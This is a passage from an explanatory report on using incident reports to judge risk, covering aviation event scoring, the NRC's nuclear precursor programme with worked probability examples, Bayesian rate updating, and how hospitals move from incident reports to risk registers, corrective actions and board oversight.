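ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2021) explains that analysts can add up such values to find the cumulative risk of a batch of events. Suppose a country has 900 incidents at S4 and one at S1 in a year. The S4 incidents contribute 45,000 and the S1 incident 50,000, for a total of 95,000. If a reviewer reclassifies the S1 incident as S2, the total falls to 50,000, although no flight has become safer. A year-on-year trend in the total may reflect only a few incidents and one analyst's view of them.

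One argument for steep steps is that the hospital matrix counts a death as only five times as bad as a negligible injury of the same likelihood, a ratio few people would accept. Steps that multiply may also be easier to read. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with a total of 2,699 participants and found that labels spaced this way helped people understand a matrix, though matrices were not always better than plain text.

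But even if the values change in a sensible direction, the size of each step may still be wrong. The values are relative weights and do not give the chance of an accident per flight or per year. Estimating that chance requires a different method, such as the whole-plant probability models that nuclear regulators use. An authority that publishes a total should also give the number of incidents in each colour and describe each red one, so that readers can see what changed the total.

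### How airline investigators judge reports in practice

*Analyzing Near-Miss Events* (Macrae, 2007) examines how 26 investigators at five airlines and two national safety agencies decided which reports mattered. The research included about 400 hours of observation at the largest of the airlines, where investigators talked through 464 reports as they assessed them.

The investigators asked what would still have prevented a disaster if the reported event had gone further. They did not score reports by the worst possible outcome, because almost any fault can contribute to a crash. One investigator remarked that on that basis "every incident would be a catastrophe". They pointed to the Concorde that crashed near Paris in 2000 after it ran over a strip of metal on the runway. In one investigator's view, each of the factors behind that accident occurs every day.

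This is close to the reasoning of the European scheme, which came later, but it can lead to a different rating. Suppose a ground-proximity warning works as designed and tells the pilots of a 150-seat airliner to pull up, which they do in time. Under the European scheme, an analyst who assumes that late recovery and protections remained counts 3 for the warning system and 1 for each of the others. The total of 5 gives X3, a yellow score. The investigators called such a case "as bad as it gets", because they thought nothing else stood between the aircraft and the ground. An analyst who agreed would count only the 3 for the warning system, which gives X2, a red score.

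The investigators also looked at how well each control worked. A collision warning worried them more if it surprised everyone than if the crew expected it and the controller had also noticed the conflict. In another case, a crew tried to lift off at too low a speed because a marker on the airspeed dial was in the wrong place. The other pilot should have caught this, but the angle of the dials made them hard to read from that seat. The investigators concluded that the cross-check was weak on every aircraft of that type, which the airline could not have learned from a score for the single event.

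The investigators paid attention to small events that resembled each other. Over two months, about ten reports described improperly secured cargo. None of the incidents had done much damage, and an analyst scoring them one at a time would probably rate most of them low. The investigators traced them all to the same terminal and began to suspect a problem with how staff there loaded aircraft. The European scheme doesn't prevent this kind of comparison, since the regulation describes green scores as data for deeper analysis, but a busy office that starts with the red reports may never get to the green ones.

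Judgement of this kind depends on experienced people. Investigators told Macrae that they had missed or misread early signs in the past. Macrae did not test whether their judgements predicted accidents better than a formal score, or how often two investigators would have reached the same view. A formal score at least records the accident the analyst had in mind and the barriers they counted, so others can challenge it. An organisation can combine judgement with a formal score by requiring a score and a short written reason, and letting an experienced investigator override the score as long as the original stays on file.

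When deciding what to do about an event, the investigators considered how serious it was, what the airline could learn from it, whether someone was already dealing with it and whether a fix was practical. When a pilot's seat slid forward during landing, they thought it was potentially very dangerous. But engineers had already replaced the slightly worn rails and asked the manufacturer for advice, so the investigators decided to wait for the manufacturer's reply.

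## Estimating accident probability from incident reports

Unlike the European aviation scores, the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme gives the probability of an accident. It estimates how likely an event or fault at a US nuclear power plant was to lead to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down. An event or fault with a probability above a set threshold is called a precursor.

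In 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, a committee reviewing the NRC's 1975 study of reactor risk recommended that analysts apply the study's methods to potentially serious events as they occurred, according to NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). An inquiry after the accident called for systematic evaluation of operating experience across the industry, and the NRC then set up the programme.

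### From a plant's report to a probability

1. The plant's operator sends the NRC a report. Federal rules set out which events and faults it must report.
2. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, an NRC contractor, screen the reports, of which there are about 100 to 200 a year. They keep a report if the reactor shut down with complications, if the plant lost offsite power, if a safety system could not have worked, or if they think the event could have led to core damage. They drop about 85%.
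3. An NRC analyst looks for a simple reason to stop. The equipment may have been faulty but still able to do its job, or out of service for less time than the plant's operating rules allow. The analyst also searches the plant's other reports for faults that overlapped with this one.
4. If no such reason exists, the analyst takes the NRC's risk model of that plant and sets the failed equipment to "failed", so that its probability of failure becomes 1. The analyst also estimates whether the crew could have repaired it or found another way to do its job.
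5. A second analyst and a manager check the work. If the result reaches the threshold, the operator has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the analysis and sends it to the plant to learn from.

The analyst can skip the modelling if NRC inspectors have already estimated the risk of the same fault. But inspectors make such estimates only when the operator has done something wrong, so a programme that relied on them alone would miss faults that raise the risk without any operator error. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes an emergency generator failure at the Sequoyah plant in 2023 that the NRC could not attribute to any error by the operator. A separate analysis estimated that the failure added 10 in a million to the probability of core damage at one reactor and 5 in a million at the other.

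### Event trees and fault trees

The plant risk model combines event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a disturbance and branches at each control meant to keep it from becoming an accident. One common disturbance is a loss of offsite power, the grid electricity for a plant's pumps and instruments. On 14 November 2025 a contract worker at a US plant touched energised equipment and died. The NRC reported that the accident also cut offsite power to the circuits that feed safety equipment, and that all three emergency diesel generators started as designed. The precursor programme measures only the danger to the reactor, so a worker's death does not raise the result.

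The following plant and its numbers are invented. It has two emergency generators, A and B, and a steam-driven pump that can cool the reactor for some hours without them. After a loss of offsite power, the event tree has three possible paths:

| Do the generators supply power? | Does the pump cool the reactor until power returns? | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Safe | 0.999 |
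| No | Yes | Safe | 0.001 × 0.975 = 0.000975 |
| No | No | Core damage | 0.001 × 0.025 = 0.000025 |

The 0.001 comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The plant has no emergency power if generator A fails AND generator B fails, OR if a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, disables both. Idaho National Laboratory distinguishes between a generator failing to start, failing to take the electrical load and failing to keep running. In this example the three probabilities are 0.005, 0.005 and 0.01.

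Analysts add small probabilities joined by OR, which gives 0.02 for each generator. They multiply probabilities joined by AND, provided the failures are independent. With a probability of 0.0006 for the shared cause, the result is

0.02 × 0.02 + 0.0006 = 0.001.

### Calculating the danger from an event or a fault

If the disturbance actually happened, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability. This is the probability of core damage given the event, with whatever equipment had failed or was out of service at the time. For a loss of offsite power at the invented plant, it is 0.000025, or 25 in a million. If generator A had been broken, only generator B and the pump would have remained. Generator B can fail by itself or through the shared cause, so the result would be

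(0.02 + 0.0006) × 0.025 = 0.000515, or 515 in a million.

The event would have been about 20 times as dangerous, although from the control room it might have looked much the same.

If generator A was broken but the plant never lost offsite power, the analyst calculates how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted:

increase = (rate with the fault − normal rate) × duration

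Suppose the invented plant loses offsite power once in 50 years, or 0.02 times a year. Its normal rate of core damage is then 0.02 × 0.000025, or 0.5 in a million per year. With generator A broken, the rate is 0.02 × 0.000515, or 10.3 in a million per year. The difference is close to 10 in a million, or 1 in 100,000, per year. If the fault lasts 94 days, the increase is

0.00001 × 94/365 = 0.0000026, or 2.6 in a million.

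The threshold for a fault is 1 in a million, so this fault is a precursor. If the staff had found it after 30 days, the increase would have been 0.8 in a million and the NRC would not have counted it.

Duration matters as much in real cases. For 9 days in July 2024, a generator at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland could not have done its job. Hunter puts the resulting risk at 0.1 in a million. At the same rate, the risk would have reached the threshold after about three months.

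If a reactor shuts down while equipment is faulty, the analyst does both calculations and uses the higher result. The NRC has names for the more serious results, and NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the matching colours for inspection findings:

| Probability of core damage | Name | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Not a precursor | Green |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Precursor | White |
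| 10 to 100 in a million | Precursor | Yellow |
| 100 in a million or more | Important precursor | Red |
| 1,000 in a million or more | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress | Red |

The threshold for events is higher at some plants. To keep routine shutdowns out of the count, the NRC compares each event with a permanent loss of the reactor's normal cooling at the same plant. If the probability of an accident after that loss is above 1 in a million, that probability becomes the threshold. In March 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut part of its offsite power. The NRC's estimate was 6 in a million, but Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million, so the fire was not a precursor. A loss of offsite power at South Texas in July was a precursor, although its estimate was only 4 in a million. A count of precursors therefore doesn't show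 which plants had the most dangerous events.

### What the programme has found

The NRC reported that no event at a commercial reactor in fiscal year 2025 met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence". Those criteria include significant precursors, so there were no significant precursors that year. There were smaller faults, such as water getting into the oil system of an emergency generator at Hope Creek in New Jersey, which the NRC provisionally rated White. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (June 2026) gives the full count of precursors for the year.

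For 2024, Hunter gives these figures:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports from plants | 165 |
| Dropped at screening | 141 |
| Analysed | 24 |
| Precursors from those reports | 9 |
| Precursors with no plant report | 1 |
| Total precursors | 10 |

The nine precursors came from eight reports because the NRC counted one failed generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania against both reactors there. The precursor with no plant report entered the count through an inspection finding. A generator at Waterford had failed a 24-hour test, and the NRC calculated that it had been unavailable for 94 days. The NRC found that four of the five precursors in 2023 had no plant report. Over the two years, a programme that relied on plant reports alone would have missed a third of precursors, even though reporting is a legal duty. One reason may be that operators do not usually have to report the failure of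 one generator or pump when another can do the same job.

Six of the ten precursors in 2024 involved emergency generators or their cooling. Generator failures led to 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, equalling the record from 1990 to 1992. Together, these failures give the NRC a reason to check generators at other plants, even though any one of them might look like an ordinary repair.

The NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history, compared with 149 from 2008 to 2017. But two of the 74, both losses of offsite power, made up about 65% of the total risk. An industry could therefore halve its number of precursors and barely reduce its risk, while a single severe event could double the risk in a year with few precursors.

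Hunter found no statistically significant rise in precursors of any kind and concludes that plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. Only two important precursors occurred in ten years, too few to support this conclusion for the most dangerous events. If important precursors occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for their long-run average runs from about one in 40 years to seven in ten years, so a large rise could easily go undetected. The total risk also showed no trend, but it depends mostly on the same two events.

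These trends can influence how closely the NRC inspects plants. The NRC reviewed precursors along with inspection findings and other indicators before revising its inspection programme in 2026, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

A model cannot assign a probability to a type of failure it leaves out. In 2024, most of the NRC's plant models did not include fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts had to assess those risks separately, often in words. The NRC had added earthquakes to all its models by the end of 2017 and added high winds in 2020. A fault that fell just under the threshold in 2015 might therefore count as a precursor today, which makes long-term trends harder to read.

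Overlooking a dependence between failures causes larger errors. In the invented plant, an analyst who forgot the shared cause would put the chance of losing both generators at 0.0004 instead of 0.001. The error grows once generator A has failed. Suppose a badly made part caused the failure, and generator B has a one in ten chance of having the same defect. The 94-day fault would then add about 15 in a million instead of 2.6, enough to move it from White to Yellow. The analyst therefore needs to know why the generator failed, which may not be in the plant's first report.

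The duration can also be uncertain. Staff usually test standby equipment about once a month or less often, so a generator that fails a test may have been broken since the last successful one. At D.C. Cook in Michigan, a generator failed a test in May 2024 and staff blamed corroded connections. It failed again in July, and they traced the problem to a defective electronic unit. The operator decided that the same unit had caused the May failure, and the NRC's analyst used a duration of 63 days. If the May failure had a different cause, the true duration was probably shorter, but the result was below the threshold even with 63 days.

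Two faults can be far more dangerous when they overlap than when they occur at different times. Suppose that during the invented plant's 94-day fault, staff took generator B out of service for five days of maintenance. With generator B out, only the pump could have prevented core damage after a loss of offsite power. Those five days add about 7 in a million to the probability of core damage, nearly three times as much as the other 89 days.

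Finding such overlaps requires complete records of what was out of service and when. NRC analysts search the plant's reports from up to a year before the event, but these omit failures that operators do not have to report. Inspection reports and conversations with NRC staff supply only some of the missing information.

Some results also depend on what the analyst thinks the crew would have done. At Grand Gulf in Mississippi, a faulty relay stopped an emergency cooling pump during a test in September 2024. The NRC's analyst assumed that the fault had existed for a year but that operators could probably have restarted the pump. The estimate was 0.8 in a million, just below the threshold for a precursor, and a less optimistic assumption about the operators could have pushed it over. The NRC tells analysts to test, where they can, how much such assumptions change the result. Those tests are worth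 looking for when a result is close to a threshold.

### Updating a rate without a plant model

Few hospitals or companies have a model like the NRC's, but they can still use reports to revise their estimate of how often a particular kind of event will happen. Bayesian updating, a standard statistical method, combines an earlier estimate (the "prior") with the new count and gives more weight to whichever is based on more data.

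Suppose a hospital expects staff to connect the wrong bag of blood once a year. It is not very sure of this, and treats the estimate as if it came from one event in one year of observation. Statisticians describe such a prior as a gamma distribution with shape 1 (the events) and rate 1 (the years). Staff then report four such events in a year. The new estimate is

(shape + reports) / (rate + years) = (1 + 4) / (1 + 1) = 2.5 a year.

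This estimate lies between the one event the hospital expected and the four that staff reported. It is still uncertain, with a 90% probability that the true rate is between about 1.0 and 4.6 events a year.

The calculation assumes that staff report every event. If they report only half, a year of reports is worth only half a year of full observation:

(shape + reports) / (rate + capture rate × years) = (1 + 4) / (1 + 0.5) = 3.3 a year.

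It would be wrong to double the four reports to eight and use the first formula, which gives 4.5 a year. That counts four events nobody saw as observations, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

When the capture rate is very low, the prior strongly influences the estimate. At the 14% capture rate that the HHS Inspector General found in 2012, the formula gives 4.4 a year, while dividing the four reports by 0.14 gives 29. A gap that large suggests the prior is wrong. The hospital may have based it on an old incident log that had also missed most events, in which case the prior needs correcting too.

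The method also assumes that events are independent and that both the event rate and the capture rate stay constant. Four wrong bags in one night after a computer failure are closer to one event than to four. If the hospital ran a reporting campaign halfway through the year, it should do a separate calculation for each half, using that half's capture rate.

### Do minor events predict major ones?

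An organisation learns almost nothing from counting rare accidents. If it expects one accident in 1,000 years and has none for ten years, the same formula changes the estimate to one in 1,010 years. Organisations therefore count smaller events and hope that these show whether a major accident is becoming more likely. The US Department of Energy (2025) describes near misses and other concerns reported by its sites as possible "leading indicators" of future events, but does not test whether they are.

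The belief that minor and major events rise and fall together goes back at least to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official. In 1931 he estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Even if such a ratio held across many workplaces, preventing 300 harmless accidents would not necessarily prevent one serious injury, which may have other causes.

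The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, shows how misleading the totals can be. An independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its refining processes were safe. Better gloves and handrails lower injury rates without making a tower less likely to overfill with fuel.

A minor event is a much better guide to the probability of a major accident when it involves the same controls. For example, the crew in the near miss before the 1974 mountain crash had misunderstood the same instruction as the crew that crashed. As Connell notes, reports can also show how people notice a problem and recover from it, which helps an analyst judge whether the next crew would do the same. A single report of this kind can justify a higher estimate, whatever the total number of reports.

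The precursor programme applies this reasoning to every case, since a fault counts only if the model contains a path from it to core damage. Nobody can check the programme's probabilities directly, because no US commercial reactor has suffered core damage since Three Mile Island. The programme also cannot identify a path that no earlier event has revealed and no model includes. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio has had significant precursors of two very different kinds, and fixing everything that went wrong in 1985 would not have stopped the leaks found in 2002. In 1985 the reactor lost its main supply of cooling water and an operator's mistake cut off the emergency supply. In 2002 the company running the plant found that leaks from cracked nozzles had damaged the head of the reactor vessel.

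## From incident reports to risk registers and changed controls in hospitals

Most hospitals have no risk model like the NRC's, so they rely on the judgements in their risk registers. An incident report therefore changes the official view of a risk only when someone edits an entry in the register.

### What a register entry contains

Formats vary, but a risk register entry usually records the rating, the controls, how well each control works, the person responsible, the next action and a deadline.

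In this invented example, a hospital's risk register has an entry for missed doses of medicines that patients need on time, such as drugs that prevent seizures. Over three months, staff file nine reports of missed doses. In seven, the ward had run out of the drug, the pharmacy was shut and the emergency cupboard didn't stock it. In the other two, the patient was away having a scan. One patient had a long seizure and recovered.

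| Part of the entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A patient misses a time-critical dose and suffers serious harm | Unchanged |
| Consequence | 4, major | 4, major |
| Likelihood | 2, unlikely | 3, possible |
| Score | 8, high | 12, high |
| Control: the electronic drug chart turns overdue doses red | Effective | Effective |
| Control: emergency medicine cupboard | Effective | Weak; lacked the drug in seven cases |
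| Responsible person | Chief nurse | Chief pharmacist |
| Next action | Remind ward staff | Change what the cupboard stocks, then check the drug charts for missed doses |
| Deadline | Next yearly review | 30 days |
| Evidence | None listed | Nine report numbers |

The old likelihood assumed ten missed doses a year, of which one in 50 causes serious harm:

10 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year, or one in five years.

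Nine reports in three months is a rate of 36 a year:

36 × 0.02 = 0.72 a year.

This hospital defines "possible" as anything from once in two years to twice a year. The true number of missed doses may be lower than 36, because an unusually bad quarter prompted the review, or higher, because staff don't report every missed dose. Any number from 25 to 100 would be rated "possible", so the hospital can change the rating without knowing the true number.

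The consequence score stays at 4 because it already reflects serious harm. An incident should raise the score only if it reveals a worse outcome than anyone had considered.

Both scores are in the "high" band, so a board that sees only the grades would see no change. It would learn much more from the new control rating. The reports also show that the wrong person had been made responsible, since a chief nurse can remind staff about doses but doesn't decide what the pharmacy stocks. The Office of the Health Ombudsman's *Snapshot Report* (2024), which examined how one Queensland health service handled incident reviews, advised health services to check that their action plans have dates and name the people responsible.

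### Four routes from a report to the register

A severity trigger sends a report to senior staff when the harm reaches a set level. It is quick and leaves little room for argument. South Africa uses one, and *Implementation of the patient safety incident guideline in district health services* examined how it worked at 16 facilities in the Western Cape. Staff there reported 577 incidents in 2023 and gave 18% of them the most severe code. They typically reported these most severe incidents within 24 hours and closed them within four days.

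A trigger that depends on actual harm leaves out near misses. In the invented hospital, it would have picked up the seizure but not the other eight reports, and an investigation of the seizure alone might have blamed one ward for poor ordering. RDaSH, the NHS trust for Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber, tries to avoid this by scoring risk separately from actual harm, but the examples in its policy mix the two. A patient bringing in a grenade counts as "catastrophic", though the policy mentions no injury. An incident in which a patient began to tie a shoelace around their neck and someone removed it counts as a near miss.

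A count threshold starts a review when enough similar reports arrive. Suppose the invented hospital reviews an entry after five related reports in a quarter. If the entry averages ten reports a year, or 2.5 a quarter, chance alone will produce five or more in about one quarter in nine. With 45 such entries, the hospital would review about five every quarter because of chance variation. Nine reports in a quarter are much stronger evidence of a real change, since chance would produce that many in only about one quarter in 900.

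Whether a threshold is reached also depends on what staff report. At the reporting rates in the 2008 US sample, a threshold of five reports would start a review after five falls, but only after about 85 catheter events. A dangerous but very rare failure might never reach the threshold.

In a thematic review, someone reads a group of reports or investigations and looks for what they have in common. This could link the reports of missing drugs even if staff had filed some under "medication" and others under "admission". But it takes time and skill, and a yearly review could find the empty cupboard many months late. Reviewers may also settle on a theme such as "medicines safety", which is too broad to show which control failed.

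The last route is a manager's judgement. Under RDaSH's current policy, managers deal with low-rated incidents themselves and pass on themes "when indicated". An older RDaSH policy made a serious incident group responsible for adding corporate risks to the register "where appropriate". An experienced manager can recognise an important report that meets no set criteria. But "when indicated" and "where appropriate" are little help to an inexperienced manager, who may not know about similar reports from other wards. Managers may also be reluctant to put a weakness in their own service on the register.

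### England's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework

Until recently, English hospitals decided which incidents to investigate mainly by severity. The Serious Incident Framework of 2015 required them to investigate every incident that met the definition of "serious". They usually used root cause analysis, which works backwards from an event to its causes. The framework was meant to reduce the "industry" of investigation and encourage learning, but according to *How were patient safety incidents responded to*, criticism continued.

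NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* replaced the Serious Incident Framework in August 2022, and NHS trusts had to follow it from autumn 2023 (Couto and Welch, 2026, *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*). The new framework abolished the "serious incident" category and its threshold. Trusts now decide what to investigate, except where national rules require an investigation, such as for any death that was more likely than not due to problems in care.

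NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) sets out four planning steps:

1. Examine past incidents along with other evidence, such as complaints and investigation reports.
2. Describe the safety problems they reveal, and agree the list with staff, patients and outside bodies.
3. Find out what improvement work is already under way on each problem.
4. Decide how to respond to each type of incident.

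The response depends mainly on how well the trust understands the problem. If it doesn't know the causes and has done little about the problem, it should investigate or use a quicker method, such as a structured discussion with the staff involved. If it knows the causes, is working on them and is checking the results, it can focus on that work. It may then just record a new incident and support the people affected, provided its integrated care board (the regional NHS body that oversees it) agrees. If the trust can't tell which of these situations applies, it should first assess the incident, for example by reviewing the patient's notes.

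Trusts publish these plans and should review them every 12 to 18 months, and more thoroughly at least every four years. They should also consider responding to any incident not covered by their plan that reveals an unexpected level of risk.

The main argument for this approach is that a tenth investigation of the same kind of fall will probably teach a hospital little, while the staff who carry it out could be preventing falls. But a trust may be wrong about how well it understands a problem. In the invented hospital, the old register entry rated the cupboard "effective". A trust that relied on this rating could have stopped investigating missed doses, and so lost the evidence that the rating was wrong. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Broken trust* endorses the framework but warns that trusts with poor cultures might use their new freedom to avoid investigations they should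 do.

### How two trusts chose their priorities

Royal Berkshire NHS Foundation Trust's *Patient Safety Incident Response Plan* (2025) drew on 35,914 incidents that staff had reported over two years. For the second year, the trust did a weighted analysis of several sources, including more than 8,000 incidents, 28 investigations, 11 inquests, 306 complaints and its risk register entries. Based on the average number of incidents reported per year, the trust had commissioned about one investigation for every 640 incidents.

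The trust chose five priorities: patients whose condition is deteriorating, medicines, discharge and transfer, maternity, and nutrition and hydration. It left out falls, although they were among the three most frequently reported types of incident. It included nutrition and hydration partly because many near misses, in areas such as feeding tubes, suggested a hidden risk. The trust clearly did more than rank incidents by number, but its plan doesn't show how much weight each source carried.

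University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust's *Patient Safety Incident Response Plan* used data from 2018 onwards, including the risk register. At a planning day in May 2023, staff and outside partners proposed priorities, and the trust chose ten. It planned to investigate five and rely mainly on existing improvement work for the other five, which included falls and pressure ulcers.

The investigations went slowly. According to an update in February 2025, the trust had commissioned two of the five, on missed doses of critical medicines and on deteriorating patients, only the month before. It had not started the one on patients under the care of several specialties. It had reviewed unsafe discharges by other methods, and it no longer expected to learn anything new from investigating emergency department crowding. The position on pressure ulcers improved at first but worsened after a national change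 in reporting, and the trust asked for a further inquiry.

### Do incidents change the register?

In both plans, the trust uses the risk register to help choose which incidents to investigate. In the invented example, the reverse happens, and incidents lead someone to correct the register. The two steps depend on each other. If nobody corrects the entries, the next plan will rely on old ratings.

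The charity Patient Safety Learning looked at 13 plans from the 206 organisations in its collection. Some trusts explained in detail how they would decide whether to investigate, and a few gave no criteria. The plans said little or nothing about how trusts would make sure that staff carried out recommendations and checked the results, which is the stage where a finding should become a changed control. Trusts may describe this in other documents, and 13 plans are a small sample.

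Investigation reports offer more direct evidence. Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, sorted the recommendations from 14 investigations at one large English mental health trust. Their categories include training, new paperwork, IT changes and sharing the investigation's findings. None is for revising a risk assessment or register entry, although the researchers may have put such recommendations under another heading. An earlier review by some of the same researchers found little empirical work on how investigations in mental health care lead to improvements.

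### What evaluations of the new framework found

In October 2025, HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* reported that NHS staff welcomed the move away from blaming individuals, but that many lacked the time, training and expert support to use the new methods. By July 2025, 21,952 staff had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course and 6,598 had completed every module. Some staff took the course and carried out investigations in their own time. Staff were keen to use thematic analysis but found it difficult, which matters because the framework expects trusts to learn from groups of incidents. HSSIB interviewed only its own investigators and teachers. They meet staff from many trusts, but mostly on courses and during investigations, so the staff they describe may not be typical.

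HSSIB also found that coroners' expectations influence how trusts respond to a death. *PSIRF*, an article by the law firm Weightmans, cites a July 2025 press report that some trusts had begun running old-style investigations alongside the new ones to satisfy coroners. These trusts do the work of both systems and free little time for improvement.

Challinor and colleagues compared seven reports from the last year of the old framework with seven from 2024, under the new one. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on eight questions, and the average rose from 1.09 to 1.73. The score for involving patients, families and staff showed the clearest gain, rising from 0.86 to the maximum of 2. However, the scoring tool was designed for the new kind of investigation, so it favours the newer reports.

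The main national evaluation, the RESPONSE Study, was due to run until May 2026. In August 2026 its news page listed one paper, *Closing investigations*, for which researchers interviewed 49 staff at six trusts about the old framework.

### Strong and weak corrective actions

Safety specialists rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Challinor and colleagues used a simplified version of a ranking from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The right-hand column applies their version to the invented hospital.

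| Strength | What the action does | Example for missed doses |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest: elimination or substitution | Removes or replaces the hazard | Patients arrive on the ward with three days' supply, so their first doses don't depend on ward stock |
| Middle: design controls | Changes equipment or surroundings so that safety depends less on what staff do | The cupboard reorders a drug automatically when stock runs low |
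| Weakest: administrative controls | Tries to change what people do, through training, policies or reminders | An email asks nurses to order drugs before the pharmacy closes |

Retraining is weak because staff forget, leave or get interrupted, and a nurse who knows the rule still can't give a drug that isn't available. But it is quick, and cheap enough that an investigator can usually recommend it without asking for money.

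Most of the recommendations in both sets of reports were of the weakest kind:

| | Old framework | New framework |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 7 | 7 |
| Recommendations | 57 | 136 |
| Elimination or substitution | 2 (4%) | 1 (1%) |
| Design controls | 8 (14%) | 14 (10%) |
| Administrative controls | 47 (82%) | 121 (89%) |

The rise from 82% to 89% is small enough to be due to chance, and the incidents also differed. All seven newer investigations concerned homicides or non-accidental deaths, while the older ones included a medication error and a case of aggression. The percentages therefore can't show that the new framework weakened recommendations, but they also provide no evidence that it strengthened them.

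The average report made about 8 recommendations under the old framework and 19 under the new one. Almost all the extra recommendations were administrative. For example, recommendations to update a procedure rose from 3 to 25, and those to check that staff complied with a task rose from 2 to 15. Managers now have many more actions to track from each report, and may find the few strong ones harder to notice.

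The trust also completed fewer of these investigations, down from 28 a year to 7. If the seven older reports were typical of the 28, the number of recommendations above the weakest level fell from about 40 a year to 15. These figures don't include actions from the shorter reviews that the new framework encourages, which may have made up some or all of the difference.

The most common recommendation under both frameworks was to remind staff of an existing policy or standard. Challinor and colleagues suggest this is because investigators compare what staff did with what the policy says, and then recommend following the policy. An investigator who watched the work might find out why staff depart from the policy. NHS England's guide recommends this, but HSSIB found little evidence that trusts do it. In the Western Cape, too, the reporting system led mainly to attempts to change staff behaviour.

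Strong controls can be harder to find in mental health care, where the danger often depends on what a patient decides to do. Challinor and colleagues mention one example, alarms on the tops of doors, which reduce the risk that a patient will use a door for hanging. The ranking predicts how reliable a type of action will be, but it doesn't measure results. A badly designed alarm that staff learn to ignore could do less good than a well-run training course, so a hospital should test strong actions as well as weak ones.

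### Does incident reporting reduce harm?

Changing what the cupboard stocks is a change in procedure, and it is working if fewer patients then miss doses. The hospital can check this within weeks, because the electronic drug chart records missed doses whether or not anyone files a report. It is much harder to establish whether fewer patients come to serious harm, because at an expected rate of 0.72 cases a year, a single hospital could go two years without one even if the cupboard were still empty.

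Much of the available evidence, such as the US Inspector General's 2012 count of policy changes, records changes in procedure but not whether later patients were safer. The Western Cape study concludes that the reporting system improved patient safety, but it relies on 15 interviews and one year of incident data. These can show that staff believed care had improved, but not that harm fell.

Research summaries are more pessimistic. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a 2025 study of health service staff's views in Australia and elsewhere, cites earlier research as clear evidence that current ways of reviewing incidents do not effectively reduce preventable harm. It also notes limited improvement in the rates of such incidents in Australia, the United States and other countries, despite large investments. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned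 From* likewise calls progress over the past 20 years limited.

These trends are a good reason to doubt that reporting has produced large gains, but they can't rule out smaller ones. Patients may have become older and sicker, or hospitals may have become better at detecting harm, and either change could hide a benefit. The trends also don't separate hospitals that fixed their controls from those that only collected reports, so the problem could be how hospitals respond to reports rather than reporting itself.

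A convincing test would compare similar hospitals with and without a new way of using reports, and measure harm by reviewing patients' records. If 25% of patients suffer harm, as in the Inspector General's 2018 sample, researchers would need to review about 4,500 records in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 22.5%. Clustering within hospitals would raise that number.

Researchers might have been able to make such a comparison in England, because 17 organisations tested an early version of the new framework before the rest adopted it. NHS England says that an independent evaluation of these early adopters found widespread support for the framework, but gives no figures on harm. Every NHS trust now has to use the framework, so researchers can no longer compare trusts that have adopted it with those that haven't. They could still compare trusts that put money and trained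 staff into it with trusts that did not, though the trusts that invested may have been safer to begin with.

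## How boards and internal auditors check that reports are used

A wrong rating can stay in a risk register for years if only the manager who wrote it looks at it. In the invented hospital with the missed doses, the register listed the emergency medicine cupboard as "effective" until nine reports prompted a review. Somebody who doesn't run the cupboard needs to compare the register with the incident log and tell the board when they don't match.

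### Who does what

Managers are responsible for the risks in their area. The chief pharmacist, for example, rates the risk of missed doses and runs the controls and carries out the actions to reduce it. A risk or patient safety team sets the scoring method for the whole hospital and challenges ratings that look wrong. Internal auditors test the work of both the managers and this team, and report to the board.

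The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) calls this arrangement the Three Lines Model. The latest version, from July 2026, is in the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026). *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that auditors may advise managers but should not take decisions for them. Otherwise, they would later have to audit their own decisions.

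Banks have worked out the division of responsibilities in more detail. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, expects managers to assess their own controls and report the ones that fail. Under the Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), the risk team should form its own view of each major risk and keep evidence that it has challenged the managers. Auditors should check that managers fix problems promptly, and tell the board which problems are still open. They should also judge whether the whole system suits the organisation and whether staff follow it.

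In a small hospital, one patient safety officer may score the reports, keep the register and check both. The Basel Committee lets small banks rely on separated duties and an independent review. A small hospital could similarly ask an outside auditor to do the check.

### What a board needs to see

"Staff reported 412 incidents this quarter, up 8%" tells a board almost nothing, because the rise could mean more harm or better reporting. This table shows what would help the board of an invented hospital:

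| What the board needs to know | Example |
|---|---|
| Which ratings changed, and why | Missed doses went from 8 to 12 after nine reports |
| Which controls failed | The emergency cupboard lacked the drug in seven cases |
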